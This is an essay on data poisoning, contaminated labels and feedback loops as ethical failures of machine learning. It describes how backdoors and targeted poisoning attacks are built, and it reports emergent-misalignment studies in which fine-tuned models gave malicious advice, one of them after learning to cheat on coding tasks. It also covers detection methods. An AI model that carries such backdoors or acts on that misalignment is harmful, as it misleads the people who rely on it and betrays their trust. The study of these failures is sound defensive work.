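# Data poisoning, contaminated training data and feedback loops as ethical failures of machine learning, and how to detect them

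## Four ways training data goes wrong, and what makes one an ethical failure

A machine learning program derives its rules from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a person wrote. Banks use such programs to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and the large language models behind chatbots are built the same way on a far greater scale. A fault in the training data usually becomes a fault in the program. Somebody may have tampered with the examples, or a mistake may have slipped in. The examples may contain a coincidence that the program treats as a rule. Or the program's own earlier decisions may have determined which examples the data includes.

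Any of these can produce wrong outputs. The harder question is when a wrong output is also a moral wrong and who is responsible for it. People who agree about the engineering disagree about this. A hypothetical lender with 10,000 past loans illustrates the problem.

### Fitting a model to examples

Each of the lender's records holds what the lender knew about a borrower on the day of the loan (income, debts, postcode, the broker who brought in the application) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) calls the first group of entries the features. The last entry is the label, which the model learns to predict.

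A model is a program with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights, which the textbook compares to knobs. Training starts with the knobs at random settings. The training program takes a batch of records, runs the model on them, compares the predictions with the labels, turns each knob slightly in the direction that improves the predictions, and moves on to the next batch. "Improves" needs a number behind it, and that number is the loss. Over all $n$ records the training program tries to make the average loss small:

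$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of borrower $i$, $y_i$ for the label, $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the penalty on a single prediction. A common penalty for yes-or-no labels is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the model gives a borrower a 90 percent chance of repaying and the recorded label is "repaid", the penalty is about 0.11. If the label is "defaulted", the penalty is about 2.30, more than twenty times as much, and the training program adjusts the parameters accordingly. The penalty is the same whether the borrower unexpectedly defaulted or a clerk entered the wrong label.

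The lender wants a low loss on the people who will apply next year, but it cannot compute that loss because their loans have no outcomes yet. So it minimises the average loss on past borrowers and hopes that the two are close, as the same textbook's chapter on *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains. Every fault below can widen the gap between them.

As a standard check, the lender keeps another 2,000 old loans out of training as a test set and measures the finished model on them. This catches overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training records and does badly on new ones. The check catches much less if the 2,000 loans come from the same archive and share its defects.

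Large language models go through the same loop in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples gathered from across the internet. For text, the label is usually the next word, so nobody has to attach labels by hand, and nobody reads more than a small fraction of the material. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which a stronger model had generated. Fifty bad records would be half a percent of the lender's archive, five percent of a fine-tuning set that size and a tiny share of a pre-training corpus. Only experiments can settle whether the damage depends on the share of bad records or their absolute number.

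### Four faults in one archive

An employee of the lender adds records of 50 fake borrowers to the archive. All 50 have low incomes, applied through the same small broker, and repaid their loans. No genuine record mentions that broker, so the fake records are the trained model's only information about it, and the model gives a high score to anyone who applies through it. The employee's friends then apply through that broker.

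This is poisoning, the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what a model learns. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts such attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse overall, and targeted poisoning changes its answer on one chosen case. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a certain cue is present, called the trigger. The employee has built a backdoor with the broker's name as the trigger. Testing does not reveal it, because none of the 2,000 people in the test set used that broker.

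Somebody in accounts could have noticed that the lender never paid out these loans, because comparing the training file with the payment ledger would show 50 missing payments. Cinà and colleagues also recommend ordinary security measures, namely access control and audit trails. Access control would have done little here, because entering loan records was part of the employee's job. Anyone who read the audit trail would see 50 loans from one unknown broker, all entered under one login.

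Contamination is corruption of training data that nobody intended. It includes wrong labels, unsuitable documents and test questions that leak into the training set. The lender, for example, once bought a smaller firm and imported its 300 loans. The smaller firm's system wrote 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted", and the lender's system does the reverse, so the import reversed the meaning of all 300 labels. If the true default rate was 10 percent in both the whole archive and the imported file, the recorded rate after the import is 12.4 percent in the archive, which could pass for a bad year, but 90 percent in the imported file. The engineer who wrote the import could have caught the error just by counting defaults by source. If the smaller firm did all its business in one valley, the model has now learned that people from the valley do not repay their loans.

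Large firms do miss errors as plain as this. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, found that coding errors in Equifax's internal software had led the credit bureau to send lenders inaccurate scores for several hundred thousand consumers. Equifax has said that the underlying credit files did not change and that fewer than 300,000 people saw their score move by 25 points or more, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). The parallel is loose because these errors were in the scoring software, not in a training set, but any lender that trained a model on those scores would have included the inaccurate ones in its training data.

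In the postcode case, every record is true. A factory closed in one town during the years the archive covers. Its workers lost their wages, and many defaulted. The lender's records have no field for the employer, so postcode was the closest available proxy for the real cause and became a strong predictor of default. The workers have since found other jobs or moved away, but the model still lowers the score of a nurse who applies from that postcode this year and has no connection with the factory. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it and fails elsewhere.

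The textbook describes a real and more expensive case that its authors encountered. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease. A test set collected the same way would have shown the same high accuracy. Likewise, the lender's 2,000 test loans from the factory years confirm the pattern. A loan officer who knew the town could have identified the problem, as could an analyst who tested the model on loans made after the closure.

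The lender now starts using the model and plans to retrain it each year on new loans. Only the people it approves can repay or default, so only they produce new labels. If the model turns away nearly everyone from the factory town, next year's data will contain almost nobody from there, and the old defaults will remain almost the only evidence about the town. Defaults eventually reveal mistaken approvals, but no record shows which refusals were mistaken. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs shape the data used to train it or a later model.

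In credit scoring, one remedy for this problem is reject inference, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes as assigning labels to the applicants whom the lender refused. These labels are guesses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures how badly the feedback loop can mislead a lender about its own model. It simulates a lender that picks applicants by score, waits for the outcomes and retrains on the people it accepted. Judged on past accepted clients, the model seemed to have a bad-loan rate of about 1.4 percent among the applicants it would approve. On a representative sample of new applicants, the rate was about 21 percent.

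The simulation is harsh. In the runs that vary the acceptance rate, for instance, only 30 percent of applicants are good risks. On data from a real lender, Monedo, estimates based on accepted clients typically missed the true figure by about 3.6 percentage points, a smaller error than in the simulation but still enough to hurt a lender. The best method Kozodoi and colleagues tried for repairing the training data helped only modestly on the Monedo data, reducing the share of bad loans among accepted clients from 23.9 to 22.1 percent.

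These measurements were possible only because Monedo had approved some loans at random. Without such a sample, even a careful analyst working from the archive alone has little chance of seeing how large the gap is. The sample costs money because some of those borrowers will default, so whether to pay for it is a decision more for the lender's management than for its data scientists.

### From an error to an ethical deviation

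The problems described so far are errors. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) give a clear account of what else is needed to make an error an ethical failure. People use the word "bias" sometimes as a description and sometimes as an accusation. Danks and London use it in an older, neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard, and point out that there are many standards. An estimate can deviate from a statistical standard, the true value in the population, while a decision can deviate from a legal requirement or a moral norm. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard but not by another.

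They illustrate this with two American professions. Women made up 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are similarly far from women's share of the population. The percentages alone can't show whether either figure deviates from a moral standard, because that depends on the standard and on how people got into these jobs or were kept out of them.

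In the lender's case, statistical error is separable from moral wrong. If the 300 flipped labels had fallen at random across the archive, and the only result was slightly less precise scores and a slightly lower profit, the model would be worse by the statistical standard, but it would be hard to name anyone the lender had treated unjustly. A model trained on error-free data could still violate the legal standard by using a fact about applicants that the law forbids lenders to use. If that fact really does predict default, removing it would make the model statistically worse. Danks and London describe this forced choice between the two standards. They even give a case for corrupting the statistics on purpose, in which a developer whose model will allocate healthcare might train it on data that show the population as it ought to be, so that the model does not prolong an unjust state of affairs.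 They conclude that a charge of bias is uninformative until the accuser names the standard and shows that the deviation from it is objectionable all things considered.

The lender's critics need a term for the narrower problem. "Ethical deviation" here means that a system's behaviour departs from a moral standard and the departure can be traced to its training data. This is a working definition, not an established term. It excludes the blurry scores, because they don't depart from a moral standard. It also excludes a good deal of wrongdoing with computers, because Danks and London count five sources of bias and only one is the data. The others are using information that ought to stay out of the decision, the workings of the algorithm itself, using a model outside the setting it was made for, and misreading its output. A branch manager who mistakes a high risk score for a good one may wrong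 an applicant badly, but the training data had no part in it.

It is not always clear whether a failure comes from the training data or from how the system is used. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only on American roads. If it crashes on British roads, the fault lies with whoever put it there. But if its makers had meant it for the whole world from the start, the same crash would trace back to the training data. The same is true of the postcode example. The archive is a good record of who defaulted in the factory years, and is faulty only for the lender's purpose.

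One could object, on behalf of the people refused credit, that this is too lenient on lenders. A credit score can decide whether a family gets a mortgage, and perhaps lenders owe accuracy to the people they score, so that every avoidable error wrongs somebody. American law partly supports this view. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) found that Equifax, through its coding error, had failed to maintain "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and had also committed an unfair practice by supplying the wrong scores. The first finding still distinguishes error from failure, since a firm with sound procedures could make an error through bad luck and still comply. The finding of unfairness is closer to the objector's view. The objection has force, but it covers only avoidable errors, so it too requires more than an error: someone must have been able to prevent it.

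### Failures by intent and failures without it

Intention is the most familiar thing that turns an error into a wrong. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, divides failures mainly by intention. A failure is intentional when an active adversary tries to subvert the system for her own ends, and unintentional when the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. The catalogue lists eleven intentional failures, including poisoning and backdoors, and six unintentional ones.

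The employee's 50 borrowers go straight into the intentional half. For poisoning, the authors cite an experiment on a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner: with malicious records making up 8 percent of the data, the dose changed by about 75 percent for half of the patients. They also note that a poisoner typically breaks no access rule in the technical sense, because she sends in data as any authorised user would. The lender's employee did just that. (They say that a poisoner "contaminates" training. In what follows, contamination always means the accidental kind.)

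The other half of the catalogue fits the lender less well. The postcode belongs under "distributional shifts", where conditions change between testing and use, or under "incomplete testing". The import error and the loop have no entries. "Common corruption" refers to blurred or tilted inputs to a finished model, not false labels in its training data. These omissions are not a serious flaw, because the catalogue is presented as a living document and its general definition covers both cases well enough, since the lender's model is formally correct given its records.

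A bigger difficulty is that a failure may involve several people with different intentions. The employee meant to deceive. Whoever left the payment ledger unchecked did not, but may still be at fault. Siva Kumar and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss attackers who tamper with models that others download. They ask whether a site that hosts models fails in its duty of care if it does not check for tampering, and whether the unsuspecting developer is liable to customers. Knowledge also changes over time. In its first year the loop is an oversight. Once an analyst has explained it to the board and the board has declined to pay for a random sample, "unintentional" no longer describes it well, even though nobody has attacked anything. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained on past hiring decisions can automate old injustices "without the data scientist actively conspiring,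 or even being aware". If so, a theory based only on intent will miss a large part of what people complain about.

### Where does the wrong lie?

Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, observes that so many people design and run these systems that it may be hard to tell who is accountable. The lender is a small example, since people can agree on every fact about its archive and still give six different answers about who is accountable.

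- In the system. The model treats a nurse as a bad risk because a factory closed, and that treatment falls short of a moral standard whatever anybody at the lender meant or knew. Whoever holds this view has to say in what sense a machine can be subject to moral standards at all.
- In the attacker. Someone invented 50 borrowers in order to deceive, and the model passed the deception on much as a forged cheque does.
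- In the careless developer. Nobody wanted the 300 labels to flip, but a count by source would have exposed them in minutes. Leslie names irresponsible data management and negligent design among the causes of unsafe systems, and *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (2020) would have developers screen training data by ethical criteria as well.
- In the bad reason. The lender owes the nurse a decision that rests on something about her. A closed factory is no such thing, and it would be no better as a reason if she happened to default.
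- In the institution. No single refusal need be anyone's misconduct. But the lender runs the loop, profits from it and could pay to find out what it does, and the applicants it turns away can do none of this.
- Nowhere, for some poisoning. Suppose the employee's 50 invented borrowers had all lived in the factory town, and that she had added them, after her warnings to management came to nothing, so that the model would stop punishing the people who live there now. The records would be just as false. Some would call what she did a justified protest.

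## Bad data as an ethical failure of the system itself

The claim that the lender's model itself wronged the nurse has a careful philosophical defence and, since 2025, some experimental support. It still sounds mistaken, because a model is only a program.

### Good and evil without a mind

Western philosophers have traditionally reserved moral agency for human beings, who can deliberate, choose freely and deserve blame. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders drop those conditions and define agency by what an observer can see. They call the set of features included in a description of a system a level of abstraction. They count a system as an agent at a given level if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules that govern those changes. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect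 a threshold set on the observed features, and evil if any action violates it.

Suppose an observer of the lender sees the applications, the decisions, the repayments and an automatic retraining every January. At that level the scoring system meets all three conditions. The threshold might be that the refusal rate among people who would have repaid may be at most two percentage points higher in the factory town than elsewhere. If the system refuses 30 percent of such people in the town and 10 percent elsewhere, it has crossed the threshold, whatever anyone at the lender intended. (The lender would need its random sample of approvals to find this out.)

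*Artificial Evil*, by Floridi and Sanders, starts from the traditional division between moral evil, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. It argues that autonomous software produces harms that don't fit this division well. A lender's refusal to give a nurse a loan because of a badly calibrated credit score seems to be one of these harms, since nobody intended it and it wasn't a natural disaster. "Evil" is a heavy word for a bad credit score, but Floridi and Sanders use it to name a category that older moral vocabulary lacks. Whether the system counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described. Someone who reads the lender's code sees one fixed procedure that turns records into parameters. At that level the rules don't seem to change, so the system doesn't count as an agent, and Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence.

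Their theory separates accountability from responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains this with their comparison to dogs. A dog can save a life or wreck a room, and its owner can correct it, but few people would hold it morally responsible. Likewise, engineers can modify or delete a program that behaves badly before anyone works out which person, if any, is to blame.

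This requires much less of a machine than full moral agency. *Deep Learning and Ethics* (LaCroix and Prince, 2023) presents a four-grade scale taken from James Moor. The first and lowest grade covers anything whose actions have ethical effects, which includes almost all technology. The second covers systems with built-in safety features, the third covers systems that can apply moral principles in context, and the fourth covers agents with beliefs, free will and consciousness. The lender's model belongs in the first grade, and Floridi and Sanders's account does not require the fourth.

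### Judging data by the conduct it records

If a system's conduct can be good or bad, it makes sense to ask what kind of conduct it learned from, as Thilo Hagendorff does in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*. Engineers rate data for cleanliness, completeness, consistency, timeliness and other qualities. Hagendorff observes that much training data records human behaviour, yet none of these measures concerns the ethical quality of that behaviour. He would have developers stop collecting everything and select data from the people who are most competent or most "morally versed" for the task. A self-driving car, for example, would learn from considerate drivers rather than from all drivers.

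Hagendorff uses developmental psychology, personality tests and theories of social class to pick those people out. This is the weakest part of the proposal. He himself reports that social position, which people largely inherit, shapes how they use digital technology, so a filter for moral maturity could easily become a filter for education and money. He replies that developers should rank types of behaviour, not individuals, but that only helps if the ranking doesn't depend on who usually behaves in which way.

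His proposal also would not help the nurse. Her score fell because people who had lost their wages defaulted, and they did nothing unethical. The proposal applies better to language models, whose training examples often show one party answering another's request.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment that closely fits Hagendorff's idea. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a training set that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes as 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault leads to bad conduct in unrelated areas.

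*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports two controls in which the effect did not arise: training on secure code, and training on insecure code that the requests framed as educational. A security scanner would flag the educational set as well as the original insecure one. But giving a teacher a flawed program for a lesson is helpful, while giving one to somebody who wants working software lets that person down. Hagendorff's criterion can distinguish these cases, which a purely technical measure of code quality cannot do.

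Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, then showed that code was not essential. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers, tested them on 44 unrelated prompts, and counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct ones did. When a user needed money quickly, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work, whereas the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a human checker would miss more of them.

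The mathematics result is awkward for Hagendorff, because a wrong sum doesn't look like misconduct. He could say that confidently misinforming someone who has asked for help is poor conduct in any subject. That is a fair answer, but it makes ethical quality nearly the same as accuracy.

How often these models misbehave depends heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining coherent 99 percent of the time. In their own mixing experiments, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text produced broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. So the effect is real but strongest on artificial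 data sets, and a few careless records in a large fine-tuning set probably won't lead a chatbot to give criminal advice.

### The cause inside the model

None of the car advice mentioned bank robbery, so the model must have got that from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues looked for the source in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features out of 2.1 million, many of which a person can recognise and name. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the bad fine-tuning. Then they tested for cause and effect by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

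Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team's explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters, good and bad, in pre-training. When the new training answers are wrong, making a bad character more prominent is an efficient way to make those answers more probable and so lower the loss, but it also brings out that character's other habits.

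Later work has supported this account and traced it back to pre-training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four openly available models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering these features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62 percent of answers. The team also searched a million web documents for the origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for such traits form early in pre-training, and that directions taken from those stages still steer the finished chat model.

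This is the best evidence that the failure lies in the system. The people who posted stories about villains online did nothing wrong, and the bad car advice was only about cars. The tendency to recommend robbery was not in any single record, and it became active only when training combined the stories with the car advice.

However, the change is shallow. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model that insecure code had corrupted on 120 examples of secure code, after which its misalignment score was 0.1 percent. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5 percent, although some other kinds of misbehaviour did not return fully to normal. People rarely lose a vice that quickly, so while "character" is a convenient name for what changes in these models, it shouldn't suggest the depth or stability of a human character.

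### Comparing conduct before and after training

Anyone who thinks the failure lies in the system's behavior should test that behavior directly. The lender can easily do this by running last year's model and this year's on the same 1,000 applicants and seeing whose scores changed. The comparison would have shown a sharp drop in the valley's scores after the import of the 300 reversed labels.

Language models need more care, because their answers vary from one run to the next and any fine-tuning shifts them a little. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, use a procedure that allows for both:

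1. For each trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users at the expense of the truth), they write 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one misaligned option.
2. They put every question to the model 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after, and record how often it picks that option.
3. They fine-tune the same model on harmless data to measure how far its answers drift anyway.
4. They count the trait as having emerged only if the rise is statistically significant and larger than the harmless drift.

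Such a test covers only the questions on it, so it could easily miss a backdoor. It can also detect a problem late. When Wang and colleagues made 5 percent of a training set malicious, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The same feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test too, but deceived more on other tests.

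These results support checking activations as well as answers. Wang and colleagues caution that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had compared the model before and after a brief fine-tuning.

### Screening examples for the traits they strengthen

It would be better to remove the harmful examples before training. A method from 2025 uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or "evil". To obtain one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score that the method assigns to a training example:

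$$s(x, y) = v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer in the training set, $y'$ the answer that the model would have given by itself, $a$ the activations at a chosen layer and $v$ the persona vector. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Let the untrained model answer the request, which gives $y'$.
2. Record the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer.
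3. Subtract one from the other and measure how far the difference points along $v$.
4. Rank all the examples, remove those with the highest scores, and train on the rest.

The subtraction makes the score measure change. If a training answer flatters the user only as much as the model already would have, the example scores near zero, because training on it would change little.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on two small models and four data sets, each half harmless and half bad, with bad examples such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They ranked the examples, then retrained the models to check the ranking. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. The method took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, an older technique that estimates how a model would change if one example counted slightly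 more. A version of influence functions adapted to target persona vectors gave the best results but was just as slow.

A developer may not need to look inside the model to find the examples that matter most. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that a simple rating of how harmful each answer is could identify them too. They also found that influence scores work best on the model that produced them, so a developer who changes models should recompute the scores.

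All this works when the developer knows which trait to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of training documents that present the same seven false facts in different ways, and scores them on eight traits. The trait directions passed the usual test, separating held-out examples without error. But only sycophancy distinguished the two sets on every fact, and the difference on the "evil" direction tended to go the other way. *Knowingly Wrong* acknowledges that a screen for eight chosen traits cannot flag a data set that would cause a ninth.

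Removing answers that look bad can also fail. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment in which a misaligned teacher model guided a student model's training on the student's own answers. The researchers discarded every student answer that a judge model rated as misaligned or incoherent, about 15 to 20 percent of the total. Three student models ended up with misalignment of 39.6, 37.6 and 33.8 percent, compared with 39.3, 36.8 and 34.4 percent without the filter. The teacher was shifting the whole range of the students' answers, including the ones that looked fine.

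Chen, Lee and their co-authors try to predict the outcome from the data before any training. Leading language models did little better than chance when simply asked for a forecast. In the team's own system, one model investigates the data set for corrupting patterns, and its ratings go into a small statistical model along with how often each trait has emerged in the past. Given one case where a trait emerged and one where it didn't, the system ranks the first higher about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing the examples it flagged from a real chat data set usually improved the multiple-choice results, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. The system is useful for deciding which data sets to examine more closely, but it isn't yet accurate enough to rule out a problem in one.

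### Johnson's reply

None of these experiments shows that a computer is a moral agent, and the philosopher Deborah Johnson has argued that it can't be one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her account, computers have no mental states and no purposes that arise from a freedom to act. They have a kind of intentionality, because their designers built them to do something and their users set them to work. A program is therefore a moral entity, unlike a rock, but only a component in what people do. Johnson also fears that talk of artificial agents draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them.

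Floridi and Sanders had already conceded that their agents need no mental states, so part of this dispute is about what the word "agent" should apply to. Another reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), shows that the choice of word resolves little. It uses their levels of abstraction to show differences between human agents and computers.

Emergent misalignment somewhat complicates Johnson's view that a program carries the intentions of its makers, because it is hard to say who intended the bank robbery. Betley's team wanted to study insecure code, and a firm that fine-tuned a model on sloppy car advice would want a car adviser. Johnson can answer that people still chose the data, ran the training and released the result, and that the computer would have done nothing without them. This seems right, and it means that a system's conduct can still be its makers' concern when it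 goes beyond anything they intended.

Her worry about lost attention is harder to answer. Floridi and Sanders would have engineers correct or delete a bad system, and deleting the lender's model would protect the next applicant. But it would not get the nurse her loan or establish who owes her an apology. The system view works well for finding out that something has gone wrong, but it is inadequate for answering a complaint, so human responsibility needs its own account.

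Most of the view still holds without the word "agent", because an ethical deviation requires only behaviour that falls short of a moral standard. The behaviour of a moral entity in Johnson's sense can fall short of one, just as an agent's can.

### Whose threshold?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark is a data set with an agreed way of scoring performance on it, which presupposes correct answers. Researchers have often looked for these answers in moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. But philosophers designed such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories. Most people say they would divert the trolley but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop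 it. A utilitarian, who counts only the consequences, would do both, and a Kantian would at least refuse to push. Because the dilemma has no agreed answer, it can't be used to score a system's ethics.

A more basic complaint is that designers of ethics benchmarks assume there are objective moral facts to measure, and seldom argue for that assumption. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about values instead, because they would then have to say which values they mean and whose.

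In experiments on emergent misalignment, the measured rate depends on how researchers define misalignment. Wang and colleagues graded answers more strictly than Betley's team had, and did not count a model as misaligned merely for expressing a wish for more power. Someone else could reasonably count it and get a different rate from the same answers. Floridi and Sanders's theory also relies on human judgement, since people decide on ethical grounds how much deviation to tolerate.

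The objection is a bigger problem for certifying that a model is ethical than for showing that fine-tuning made it worse. To show that a model got worse, testers need only apply the same rubric to both versions and publish it. They don't need a complete theory of ethics, since hardly anyone will defend advising a person short of cash to rob a bank.

In the lender's case there is much less agreement to rely on. The two-point limit on the gap between the factory town and everywhere else was an arbitrary choice, and no test of the model can show what the limit should be. The lender might prefer five points because a tighter limit costs it money, and the nurse might see no reason to accept any gap at all.

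## Deliberate poisoning as a wrong done by an attacker

We can condemn the lender's employee without agreeing on a threshold. She lied to get her friends money that the lender would otherwise have refused them, which is wrong under almost every moral theory. Hers is the clearest case for the security view, which holds that the ethical failure is the attacker's, that the model is harmed by the attack, and that the remedy is defence.

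Calling the model a victim is shorthand, since a scoring program has no interests to harm. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses "victim" for whoever collects the data and trains the model. Here that is the lender, which loses the money. But someone else may suffer most. If an attacker poisons the model a hospital uses to set warfarin doses, the hospital is the victim in the survey's sense, but the patients get the wrong dose.

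### The NIST classification

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system useless (a breach of availability), make it give the answers she wants (a breach of integrity) or extract private information. Poisoning serves the first two goals.

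| Attack | Aim | What the attacker must control | What ordinary testing reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Make the model worse for everyone | Training data, sometimes a large share of it | Usually a clear drop in accuracy |
| Targeted poisoning | Change the answer on a few chosen cases | Training data | Little, unless the chosen cases are in the test set |
| Backdoor poisoning | Change the answer whenever the trigger is present | Training data and the later inputs | Little, unless the test set contains the trigger |
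| Model poisoning | Any of these | The model's parameters or the updates to them | Depends on the aim |

The employee's attack belongs in the third row. She controlled some of the records, and her friends controlled the later inputs, because they chose which broker to apply through.

One kind of targeted poisoning attacks a whole group. Someone with a grudge against the factory town could add false defaults from its postcode until the model refused everyone there. Vassilev and colleagues report that such attacks require little knowledge of the model, and that the number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the group's size. Attacking a smaller group therefore takes fewer records. They also cite a proof that any defence against these attacks has limits.

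The classification leaves out flaws that arise without an adversary. That is reasonable in a security document, but it excludes the lender's 300 reversed labels, which could hurt people in the valley as much as a deliberate attack.

The two are also hard to tell apart by looking at the data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues found that without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. A small, honest broker with 50 reliable clients could produce the same 50 rows as the employee did. The employee's rows are poison because the loans never happened and somebody lied about them, which can't be determined from the file alone.

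### Attackers and careless victims

Poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases, all involving systems that kept learning from strangers after their release. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it in less than a day, after users had taught it to make offensive statements. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. Someone also submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, to make it misclassify that family of programs.

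The security view fits the Gmail case well but Tay less well. Google had to learn from incoming mail to filter it, and the attackers exploited that. Some users wanted Tay to be offensive, but Microsoft had chosen to let strangers train a chatbot that spoke in public under the company's name.

A householder who leaves a window open is foolish, but the burglar is the one who does wrong. A bank that leaves its customers' valuables in an unlocked room also does wrong, because it owes those customers protection. The burglar is no less guilty, since blaming the bank doesn't reduce the burglar's blame. The security view is therefore right about the attacker, but it doesn't follow that a deceived developer owes nothing to the people who depend on the model.

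It also assumes that the attacker is up to no good, which some people would dispute where the poisoning is a protest.

### The attacker's advantage

The lender trains its model by minimising the average loss over all its records. An attacker who knows this can work backwards from the model she wants to the records that would produce it. Cinà and colleagues write the problem in two levels, which in simplified notation are:

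$$\max_{D_p}\; G(\theta^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

Here $D$ is the genuine data and $D_p$ the few examples that the attacker adds. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ with the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}$ on $D$ and $D_p$ combined. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses $D_p$ to maximize her goal $G$. If she wants to ruin the model, $G$ is its error on genuine cases. If she wants to change one answer, $G$ measures success on that case alone, and for a backdoor it measures success on inputs that contain the trigger.

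Solving this problem exactly is usually impractical, even when the attacker only flips labels, and the most powerful attacks assume she knows the victim's data and model. With less knowledge, she can develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the victim's. The lender's employee did not have to calculate anything, because no other record mentioned her broker.

The formula also shows why careful training does not protect against poisoning. A lender that fits its model more carefully to the file will also fit the false records more carefully. Poisoning is a betrayal as well as a harm partly because the attacker uses the victim's honest work to get what she wants.

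### 250 documents

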